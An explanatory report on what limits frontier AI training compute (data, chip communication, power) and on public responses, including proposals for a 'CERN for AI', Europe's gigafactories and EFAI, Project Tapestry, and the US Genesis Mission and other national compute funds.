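The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter shows how much text a large run needs. For a dataset of D tokens and a model with D ÷ 20 parameters, the formula used above for BLOOM and Apertus becomes:

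training compute = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, over 30 times more than the largest known training dataset. All of that text would support a training run of about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of the 2030 target.

The amount of compute that a dataset can support grows with the square of the number of tokens, so two passes through the same text would allow four times the compute if repeated text were as useful as new text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated text was nearly as useful as new text for up to four passes, and less useful after that. Images and video could add the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens, but it's unclear how much they help a model to reason.

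The data estimate covers a wide range because of these uncertainties. For the high end, Epoch AI assumed that text, images and video amounted to 6 quadrillion tokens and would double by 2030. If developers discarded 80% as poor quality and trained on the rest ten times, they would have the equivalent of more than 20 quadrillion tokens.

Developers can also have models write training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with programs that have to pass tests. DeepSeek did this for part of R1's training. Epoch AI estimated that generating a full dataset might take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the total. Developers could manage that, but nobody had shown that the method worked for the whole of a frontier model's pretraining. If the checks are unreliable, extra compute may stop improving the data, and a model trained too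 heavily on other models' output may get worse.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out between about 2027 and 2029. It also suggests that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has. Experiments in which random rewards improved Qwen's maths scores support this, though only for one family of models.

### Why more processors eventually stop helping

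Developers divide training data into batches and update the model after each one. The next batch can't start until that update is finished, and within a batch each layer needs the previous layer's results. However many processors a company buys, it can't avoid this minimum:

training time ≥ number of batches × number of layers × time per layer

In Epoch AI's example, a model with 700 trillion parameters trains on 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, split into about 233 million batches of 60 million tokens each. Processors need at least 120 microseconds per layer for each batch, mostly to exchange results and start the next calculation, so a nine-month run has time for only about 840 layers. Training takes about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP in total, close to the most that this design allows.

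To finish a larger training run in the same time, a company has to divide the work among more processors. Each one then does less arithmetic between exchanges of data and spends more time waiting. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) modeled three-month runs and found that the waiting begins to waste a significant share of the chips' capacity at about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are impossible. If training compute keeps growing 5x a year from Grok 4's level, the losses could begin around mid-2027.

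Better connections between processors could allow runs up to 100 times larger before efficiency falls. Beyond that, developers would need new training methods. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates, but above a certain size, adding examples barely improves each update. Wider models with fewer layers would also help, if they could learn as well as deeper ones. Companies could also train for longer, but they don't want to spend more than a year training a model while better methods appear.

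### How much slower compute would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve only as fast as researchers' computing for experiments allows. A slowdown then does double damage, because it limits both the training runs and the search for better methods. Since compute and the time horizon had both grown at steady rates since 2019, their model leads to a simple rule:

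future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

These are logarithmic growth rates. If compute grows half as fast, a time horizon that used to double every 7 months will take 14.

OpenAI projects that its compute will grow at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that scenario, AI that can complete a month-long task with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% reliability would be seven years, because models would reach that level later and more of the progress would happen after compute growth slows.

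To test the theory, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stayed the same and compute varied. After they adjusted for differences between models and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons. They don't treat this as decisive, because they had only two families and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

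Their dates already look too late. They started from a doubling time of seven months, but METR's estimate for the period since 2024 is 89 days. At that pace, models' horizons would grow from 16 hours in spring 2026 to a working month, about 167 hours, in early 2027.

The model's most important assumption is that extra research labour, human or AI, can't speed up algorithmic progress unless experimental compute also grows. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute is some evidence against this assumption. A compute slowdown would still probably delay AI progress, but by less than the model predicts if AI systems can do more of the research.

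*Slowdown After 2028* predicts a longer delay. Training compute would grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so an increase that takes six years at the recent pace would take 20 to 25 years.

### The public share and a national project

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that companies' share of AI computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell below 20%. The best public machines improved by 1.9x a year, but companies' best improved by 2.7x a year, which widens the gap about eightfold over six years. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. If trends continue, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a summary republished by Human Progress.

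Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a training run the US government could fund if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme, about 0.8%, or $244 billion a year today. They assumed three years of spending, with 80% going on hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing every year. A 100-day training run at 40% utilisation would then reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A separate calculation from Nvidia's expected sales gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

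Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 GW of power and concluded that chips would run short before power did. Their power estimate looks too low because they appear to have reduced it in line with the 40% utilisation. A chip doesn't use 60% less electricity just because it spends part of its time waiting for data. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 23 GW. Newer chips would need less, but power could still be a serious problem for a project on such a short schedule.

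The forecast also assumes that Nvidia could supply the chips, which a war over Taiwan might prevent. It further assumes that engineers could skip much of the usual step-by-step testing before such a large run. GPT-4.5 took more time and people than expected, perhaps partly because scaling up requires those tests.

Industry has since passed Apollo's level of spending without a national project. US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing at about $670 billion for the year, or about 2% of GDP. A government that added $244 billion would bid against these companies for the same memory and packaging, so much of its money could go into higher prices.

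The government could instead pool existing chips under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that this would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five, about a year's growth. It would require far less new hardware, but the government would need the companies' cooperation or the legal power to compel it.

### What governments can ease

Speeding up permits and grid connections is the most promising way for governments to help. A company can pay for a power line but can't approve its route, so it couldn't save much of this time on its own. Anthropic argues that the US executive branch could do a lot without new laws, and predicts that the American AI sector will need at least 50 GW by 2028. Anthropic would benefit from this policy, but its point about permits doesn't depend on that forecast. Faster approval of generators at data-centre sites could help within two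 years, while transmission lines would mostly help in the 2030s.

Equipment shortages are harder to fix. The Defense Production Act lets the US government prioritise urgent orders, including those for transformers, but until factories expand, this only makes other customers wait longer. A new chip plant needs years of work and specialised staff, so a subsidy approved in 2026 would do little for training runs before the end of the decade. Existing packaging and memory plants can grow faster, but their owners already have strong commercial reasons to expand them.

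Governments can improve access to data at lower cost by releasing public archives and settling whether developers may train on copyrighted text. Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total amount of text but more on the supply of good books and journalism. This is consistent with the Swiss experiments on Apertus's data rules, in which excluding major publishers mainly hurt performance in specialised fields.

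Public funding cannot remove the wait between one batch and the next. It could, however, support research on how large batches can usefully get and whether shallower models learn as well as deeper ones. Publicly funded groups could study these questions on much smaller machines than the leading companies use, and the work would become valuable once the largest training runs pass about 10²⁸ FLOP. They would still need a large machine to test whether their results hold at that scale.

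## Proposals for a CERN for AI

Few countries could afford to build a computer as large as those of the leading AI companies, so several groups want governments to build one together. Their usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. Plans for a "CERN for AI" differ widely. The Simon Institute, which works on international governance, found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name. Some of the proposals would add another developer of advanced models, while others would replace the existing developers.

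### What made CERN work

After the Second World War, many of Europe's best physicists left for the United States, and no European country could on its own match the American laboratories. Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, attribute CERN's success to six features. A treaty gives it political legitimacy. Its funding is large and stable enough for projects that last decades. It takes only public money and answers to no company, single country or EU body. Each member sends both a scientist and a political delegate to the governing council. Its machines and people are in one place, and visiting researchers take what they learn back to their home institutions.

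CERN's convention also bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Members could accept these terms fairly easily because discoveries like the Higgs boson can't be sold. Physicists also need only a few very large machines, which no company wants to build.

AI has none of these advantages. Companies already own the largest machines and spend far more on them than governments do. The Large Hadron Collider runs in a tunnel that CERN dug for an earlier machine in the 1980s, whereas an AI chip is out of date within a few years. A better training method can be worth billions as soon as someone finds it, and armies and spies have obvious uses for a model that finds flaws in software. CERN put its World Wide Web software in the public domain in 1993, but it's hard to imagine the members of an AI laboratory agreeing to give away something they already knew was that valuable.

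### Four versions of the idea

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants a European laboratory that builds leading general-purpose models. Hoos and Irgens also want a European research centre, but one modelled more closely on CERN.

Other proposals are mainly for shared computers. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets, petitioned for a publicly funded facility with 100,000 AI chips, where researchers would train open models. The European Commission's planned "gigafactories" are the closest to this proposal.

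A centre for safety research would study how to control advanced AI, without necessarily building the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio proposed an international network of public, non-profit laboratories of this kind in 2023. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also described a CERN-like body as a way to coordinate safety research.

In January 2026 Hassabis said he would like something more ambitious, an international equivalent of CERN in which the world's best researchers took the final steps towards human-level AI together. The Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed in 2023 by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, would go further and ban everyone else from developing the most advanced AI.

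A single international project could make AI progress faster or slower. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American chips alone would make larger models possible about a year sooner. But a project without competitors could also spend as long as needed on testing. If companies and countries outside the project kept developing AI, it would add to the competition.

### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

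CFG has published the most detailed plan. In 2024 Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, with these items:

| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips | €13 billion | €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | Markups of 28% within racks and 15% between them |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million each |
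| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |
| Total | €31.5 billion | |

That is €10.5 billion a year, roughly seven times CERN's annual budget. CFG puts the average life of AI chips at four years. Replacing the chips and their connections that often would cost about €4.5 billion a year, or three times CERN's budget.

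The power estimate looks too low. Each GB200 contains two B200 chips, so 470 megawatts leaves less than 1.2 kilowatts for each of the 400,000 chips. xAI's plans for Colossus 2 imply about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate the laboratory would need about 720 megawatts, and the extra buildings and equipment would add €3.5 billion, bringing the total to about €35 billion, at the top of CFG's range.

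Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. With the same assumptions as for the one-gigawatt site above, a 100-day training run on all of them would reach:

400,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is more than five times the compute of Grok 4. At 720 megawatts, the laboratory would be somewhat smaller than the three largest AI sites of November 2026, which had between 824 and 1,037 megawatts. So the target was about right for 2026, and it was wrong to dismiss it as extravagant in 2024.

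CFG would allow up to five campuses. If each had 40,000 superchips, one campus could train a model the size of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Linking the campuses for a single run would allow a larger model, but CFG also wants three to ten research programmes to share the machines. If ten programmes split them equally, each could use only about half of Grok 4's training compute in 100 days.

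The bigger problem is that nobody has built a CERN for AI. If recent growth continues, the largest AI site will reach about 6 gigawatts around the start of 2029. A laboratory that opened then with 720 megawatts would be about an eighth of that size. Newer chips would give it more computing power for the same money, but AI companies would have them too.

Juijn and colleagues want the laboratory to back ideas that companies neglect, such as AI systems with mathematically guaranteed limits on their behaviour. They don't want Europe to compete with American companies by using the same methods, because those companies have more experience and years of confidential research. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) would reserve at least a quarter of computing and staff spending for fundamental research. It would also accept only a tenth of the programmes succeeding, if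 those successes were important enough.

Each programme would have a director with wide freedom to hire teams and change course, as at DARPA. The director would spend three months refining the plan with outside experts before the laboratory approved it for five to seven years. This arrangement suits research better than Strategic Computing's fixed schedules did. But the initial budget lasts only three years, so the laboratory would need new money before its first programmes finished.

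### Who would control it

A board with one political representative from each member country would control the laboratory. Votes would be weighted partly by how much each country had paid, and major decisions would need a large majority. The board would appoint the executive director but stay out of daily management. Two expert boards would advise it, one auditing whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other judging whether to scale up or release particular models.

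Full members could vote and see sensitive research. Partial members would pay less and have access only to cloud services and less sensitive research. Petropoulos and colleagues want Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, alongside countries in the EU and the European Economic Area. Members could suspend or expel a country that passed on secret technology.

CFG's proposed laboratory is quite different from CERN, where each country has one vote and sends a scientist as well as a political delegate. It would take money from companies, license models and rent out spare computing power. It would be set up under an EU legal form called a Joint Undertaking rather than a treaty, because treaties take years to agree. These choices make the laboratory easier to start and pay for, but give companies more influence and make its future less secure.

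Openness is the greatest difference. CFG's laboratory would have two security tiers, with most research in the open one. The restricted tier would need defences against organised criminals and, in places, against the ordinary operations of the most capable state hackers. The laboratory would share less as its models improved. It would publish its early models, license the weights of riskier ones to approved firms, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where others could use them only as a service.

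Restricting access to the model is a sensible precaution, but it weakens the argument from spillovers. Member countries and approved companies would benefit, but researchers elsewhere would learn little.

### What the EU has done

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said she had launched the idea of a "CERN for AI". The Commission planned to raise €20 billion in public and private money for up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. When the Commission opened the call for proposals on 30 July 2026, the planned number had risen to seven, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

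Seven sites of the original size would have 700,000 chips, well over the 400,000 in CFG's plan. But different groups would run the sites, and each site would serve many customers, so Europe could still have no single team able to use the chips for a leading model.

The Commission's research programme, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), helps scientists use AI. It began as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from the EU's research budget. In October 2026 the Commission added a scheme for companies and foundations to pledge computing time, models, data or training. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to join, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. CERN itself is working with Mistral on a large AI model for physics.

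Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of using words misleadingly. They point out that the gigafactories are a series of supercomputers spread across Europe, and that the science programme is largely a collection of ordinary research calls. CAIRNE has campaigned for years for its own version of a CERN for AI, and its members would presumably benefit from one. But Hoos and Irgens are right on the facts, as neither programme has a treaty, a single research centre or long-term funding of its own.

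A newer project, the European Future AI Initiative, comes closer to a CERN for AI. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it on 2 December 2026. They plan a non-profit laboratory, owned by a consortium of states, that would hire its own researchers and choose its own projects. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives its initial funding as over €1 billion and its expected start as the second quarter of 2027.

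Much of that isn't cash. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, private partners have committed €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include the chipmaker AMD and the computing arm of the German retailer Schwarz. The seven countries are also considering providing 100 million GPU-hours a year on public machines.

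If those machines had H100s running at 40% of full speed, a year's allowance would be about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That could train more than 20 models the size of Apertus, but it is just over a quarter of what Grok 4 needed. The allowance would be very good for testing new methods at medium scale, provided the countries supply the hours in large blocks on the same machine. The laboratory plans to study models of the physical world, simulation and new ways of learning, which suits the allowance better than building a chatbot. The founders want open science but have not chosen licences for results or models.

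### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, wants to share the work without a central facility. It launched Project Tapestry in April 2026, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) lists BharatGen (India's publicly funded AI project), Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in New York, and two companies, Flower Labs and Aitomatic, as consortium members. Three more organisations were to join for the second stage.

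A central team supplies a shared base model. Each partner trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The central team reviews these changes, combines them and returns an improved base, and then the cycle repeats. In the simplest version it would average them:

new weight = old weight + average change across partners

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and training raises it to 0.56 in India and 0.52 in Australia. The average change is 0.04, so the weight in the shared model becomes 0.54. The Indian data has influenced the Australian copy without leaving India. Partners can also keep private versions of the model for their own languages or industries.

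The first trials, in India, Australia and the United States, finished in September 2026. The sites trained models together without moving their data, and training continued when a site lost its connection. But with total training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. This is awkward for a project with partners on different continents, because frequent merging needs fast connections.

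The Indian site also had more computing power than the Australian one. It finished its data early and took in only a couple of its partner's updates, so it mostly trained alone. In another experiment, an attempt to adapt a model to a particular culture changed its answers to surveys about values, but not how it behaved in open-ended use. The Alliance deserves credit for publishing these failures plainly.

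Tapestry's organisers have not yet settled most of what they need to make it a large project. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) lists data, compute, funding, and people and governance as the main obstacles. The launch announcement promised a board of major contributors, and in September the Alliance was still setting up the project's legal body. The technical team plans to start with someone else's open-weight model and build its own base model later, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* site for developers. The team still has to work out how much private data an outsider could recover from the weight updates, since keeping the data local protects it much less if the updates reveal it.

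Tapestry plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It would attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if it had enough compute, data and money. To match Grok 4, about 80 partners would each have to contribute as much compute as the largest Apertus run used, even if merging worked perfectly. At this stage, Tapestry is a useful experiment in distributed training, but its stated goal of outperforming every other model is not realistic.

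### Speed, size and competition

CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957, eight years after Louis de Broglie proposed a European physics laboratory. To avoid a similar delay, CFG proposes using a Joint Undertaking. The Commission proposed one for supercomputers, EuroHPC, in January 2018, and it existed by the end of that year. Legal form isn't the only cause of delay, though. The Commission took 17 months to open the call for gigafactories after announcing them. At its recent pace, the Epoch index rises by 20 points in that time, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

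Petropoulos and colleagues answer doubts about whether the laboratory would be big enough by pointing to DeepSeek, which did well with fewer resources than its American rivals. But DeepSeek was building on an approach that OpenAI had already introduced. A better reply is that the laboratory could be useful without leading the field. CFG's rules favour programmes that neither companies nor universities would otherwise pursue. By following them, the laboratory could advance the science with far less than €35 billion. That would be hard, because a government that has paid billions will want a model it can show to voters.

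Some critics worry that a European laboratory would intensify the race to build powerful AI. Juijn and colleagues hope it would set an example of safe development instead. A well-run public laboratory might well do so, but its example would influence companies only if its models were good enough for them to take seriously, and such models would also put pressure on competitors. A laboratory that relied on licensing fees would face the same pressure. One that concentrated on safety and shared its methods would avoid most of this problem.

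### A laboratory or an inspectorate

Critics who worry about catastrophic risks often prefer the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. They argue that the main obstacle to safe AI is a lack of enforcement, which more research won't fix. A new laboratory can't make anyone else stop a dangerous training run. Merging all the leading companies into one project could, but that seems politically infeasible. So these critics want countries to agree on limits that bind every developer and to create an agency that can check compliance.

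An inspectorate would cost much less than a laboratory. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, so €35 billion would fund the agency for about 80 years. Within the industry, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a body like the IAEA, and Hassabis wants one alongside his proposed CERN for AI.

Nuclear history supports proposals for a treaty followed by an agency less well than their advocates suggest, because the IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent, since countries signed it in 1993 and its inspectorate began work in 1997. In both cases, governments had to accept inspectors at sensitive sites. The United States and China would have to do the same for AI, since an inspectorate that excluded them would not cover most of the world's largest AI computers.

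Much of the argument over a CERN for AI is between people with different aims. The critics are probably right that inspection should come first if the aim is to limit dangerous AI, but inspection would not reduce Europe's dependence on American companies.

An inspectorate would still need researchers. Inspectors can find a gigawatt data centre in satellite images, but they can't tell from outside what it is training. They would need reliable ways to measure compute and to test models for dangerous abilities without exposing company secrets. A public laboratory with its own large computer could develop and test those methods and teach people to use them.

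Inspection would also become harder as training requires less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in five years. That is less than the Swiss universities used to train Apertus, so inspections would eventually have to cover universities too.

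## The Genesis Mission and national computing funds

Europe's shared AI laboratories are mostly still plans, but the United States already has a large programme, the Genesis Mission, that gives scientists AI models and supercomputer time. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. Canada and Britain have smaller schemes that pay for computing. Most of this money goes to people who use AI, so it could help science or business a lot without speeding up the development of more capable models.

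The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission because its 17 national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, applies this goal to all $1 trillion the country spends on research and development each year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

### The shared platform

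The order required the department to build a "closed-loop" platform for experiments, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). In a closed loop, a model proposes an experiment, laboratory equipment carries it out, and the result helps the model choose the next one. In one project, language models trained on chemistry will propose molecules that bind to rare-earth metals and release them when switched electrically. Laboratory experiments and neutron measurements will test the proposals, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*.

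Research teams that win awards also get software for running AI agents, models from private companies, and time on the laboratories' supercomputers, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

### New money and old money

| Date | Announcement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First awards, mostly to national laboratories | $320 million |
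| July 2026 | Commitments from more than 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion |
| July 2026 | Energy Department money for 278 projects | Over $250 million |
| July 2026 | Contributions from companies and other partners | Over $800 million |
| 8 October 2026 | Twelve larger "Phase II" projects | $159 million |
| 8 October 2026 | White House science package | Over $6 billion |

Some of these amounts overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the $5 billion figure but doesn't break it down by agency. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, lists some of the parts. Besides the Energy Department's $250 million, NASA expected to contribute about $100 million over several years and the Defense Department $1.5 billion. But $1.3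 billion of the Defense Department's money was for fiscal year 2027, whose budget Congress had not yet passed.

Most of the Energy Department's own contribution isn't new either. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, traces it mainly to the regular budget of the department's Office of Science and to research funds that the laboratories control. A 2025 budget law did add $265 million for AI work, but the department had awarded or offered about $614 million before the July awards. Even if that total included all the new money, about 57% of it came from existing budgets.

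Moving money from an old programme to a new one may do more good, but it adds less research than the announcements suggest. In January 2026 Farren Isaacs, a genome engineer at Yale, learned that the federal programme behind a grant he was trying to renew would end. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) reports that he then won a Genesis award for AI that designs genomes. The new award may have changed what he works on more than how much research he does. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. But when the overall budget is flat, money for a new priority has to come from other parts of that budget.

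The administration has also tried to shrink that budget. For fiscal year 2026 it requested $7.1 billion for the Office of Science, 14% less than the year before, according to the DOE Office of Science's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Congress kept the budget at about $8.2 billion. The administration has again requested $7.1 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to the office's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. It separately requested $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing, slightly more than the $1.1 billion it wanted to cut, so together the requests would have moved money towards those fields without increasing the total much. Basic Energy Sciences, which pays for much of the department's chemistry and materials research, would have lost 20%, according to AIP. Chemistry and materials research produces data that scientific AI models need.

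Both houses of Congress rejected the new office. A Senate draft would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis work in fiscal year 2027, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A stopgap law holds the department's funding at 2026 levels until 11 December, unless Congress agrees on a budget sooner. Gil told FedScoop that the mission is "limited by funding".

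The October package combines money from the government, companies, universities and charities. According to *Белый дом инвестирует $6 млрд в научные проекты* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and AI tools, and another $1 billion is for a computing hub in Georgia. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each.

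Nvidia will spread its $1 billion pledge over five years. The money will support university research, quantum computing and cloud companies that serve the government, but Nvidia hasn't disclosed the split, according to *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026). Scientists may therefore get much less than $200 million a year. Partners' pledges in July and October add up to $3.2 billion, but in November officials put industry's total contribution to Genesis at $2.5 billion. Some pledges must have appeared in both announcements or been meant for other programmes. Companies may also value credits at retail prices, which would overstate what the credits cost them.

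### What the projects are for

By October the department had selected 297 projects, which will cost it $434 million, according to *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, a UA.News article that relays a Science News report. Most are nine-month grants to small teams, but the 12 new Phase II projects run for three years and average about $13 million each.

There are 14 Phase II projects in all, including two on nuclear energy and the electricity grid that the department announced earlier. The descriptions in ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) are detailed enough to sort them by their main aim:

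| Main aim | Subjects | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for science | RNA, enzymes, particle physics, accelerators, rare isotopes, quantum error correction, quantum magnets, scientific software | 8 |
| Easing a physical limit | Fusion, geothermal energy, nuclear energy, the grid, rare-earth metals, chip design | 6 |
| Improving AI itself | None | 0 |

The count for the second group is generous. It includes Fermilab's chip project, for example, which is about chips that can survive intense radiation and extreme cold, not AI processors. Of six smaller projects that MeriTalk named in July, three are about science and three about physical limits, and none aims to improve AI either. The White House listed 18 national challenges that month, and only the one on microelectronics includes improving AI computing as a goal.

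Argonne National Laboratory's AI4HPC comes closest to research on AI itself. It will use AI to write, speed up and check software for supercomputers. Similar tools could make the code that trains AI models run faster, but the leading AI companies already use their own models to write software.

### How science funding could still speed up AI

The grid project is probably the quickest way to get more power to data centres. Connecting a new data centre takes a long time, partly because utilities have to study how it would affect the network. Better models could shorten those studies, although someone would still have to build the power lines. Fusion and new reactors are unlikely to supply much electricity to data centres before the 2030s.

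Fermilab's team hopes to cut chip design from months to minutes. If its software also worked for AI processors, Nvidia and its competitors could try more designs. But the supply of AI chips depends mainly on packaging and memory, and faster design wouldn't help much with those.

Experimental data could matter more. Reasoning models such as R1 learn from checkable answers, and automated laboratories could provide them in chemistry and biology too. Companies that join the Genesis consortium get access to the department's data and expertise in return for computing and technical help. A company could learn a lot from seeing where its model's predictions fail. But a chemistry experiment may take hours or days, while a computer can check a maths answer almost instantly, so laboratories would produce far fewer training examples.

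Genesis will also train people through a new fellowship for about 100 doctoral students, who will combine AI with another science and spend time at both a national laboratory and a company. The department wants them to finish in four years instead of the usual six or seven, so students who start in 2027 would graduate in 2031 at the earliest. Funding could reach $100 million, but only $20 million is planned for fiscal year 2027 and the rest depends on Congress, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026).

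### The National AI Research Resource

University researchers who want to study AI itself depend more on the National Science Foundation. The foundation leads the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time, data and software. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The resource started in 2024 as a much smaller pilot, using existing government computers and donations from companies.

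The administration also proposed cutting the foundation's budget from $9 billion to about $3.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, though it planned to protect AI research. Congress approved about $8.75 billion. The $434 million for Genesis projects equals about 13% of the $3.3 billion annual federal budget for non-defence AI research, but some of the Genesis money pays for work over three years and much of it supports other sciences.

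No published evaluation appears to measure what users of the National AI Research Resource achieved that they couldn't have done without it. The Atlantic Council reports that researchers still have difficulty getting enough computing, which shows demand but doesn't show what the resource has achieved. A list of users' papers wouldn't show this either, because some groups would have found another machine or answered the same question with a smaller experiment.

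### Computing funds in Canada and Britain

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund pays smaller firms directly for part of what they spend on cloud computing to build and run AI products. In November 2026 the government added C$700 million to the fund, bringing it to C$1 billion, according to *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026). So far the fund has awarded C$118 million to 89 firms, an average of about C$1.3 million.

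Suppose C$1 billion is worth US$720 million and an H100 costs $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed. At 40% of full speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the whole fund would buy:

(720 million ÷ 2) × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about as much compute as xAI used to train Grok 4. The firms' own contributions would buy more. But the fund will divide the money among many companies, and the average award so far would pay for only about three training runs the size of R1's reasoning stage. The first new round is for health and life sciences, so much of the computing will probably go into products that use existing models.

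The fund now pays a larger subsidy to firms that use computing owned and run in Canada. This should help Canadian cloud companies, but if they charge more than foreign ones, the same money will buy less computing. The government has also pledged to bring 500 megawatts of its own AI computing online. That could matter much more than the fund, since it would be about half the capacity of the largest AI site in November 2026.

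Britain's AI Research Resource is a group of public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. In June 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced funding to give open-source developers computing time (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). The scheme offers 160,000 GPU-hours, worth about $320,000 at DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour. Isambard-AI could supply them in about 29 hours using all its chips.

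Britain's whole allocation could cover roughly one run like R1's reasoning stage, starting from a model that someone else has already trained. It is far too small to train a competitive model from scratch. Divided among many developers, it would be more useful for adapting small models and testing tools.

### How to measure what the money added

Genesis offers an unusually good chance to measure how funding affects research teams. The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals and selected fewer than 6% of them. If it kept the reviewers' scores, it could compare teams just above the cut-off with teams just below it, as Sabrina Howell did with small firms that applied to the same department.

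The most direct evidence of whether Genesis funded work that would not have happened otherwise would be whether the rejected teams did their projects anyway. If most found other money within a year, Genesis mainly made the funded work happen sooner. Evaluators could also compare the papers, software and datasets of the funded and rejected teams. To judge the effect on AI, they would have to find out whether AI companies used any of the results, and how long those companies would have taken to produce something similar.

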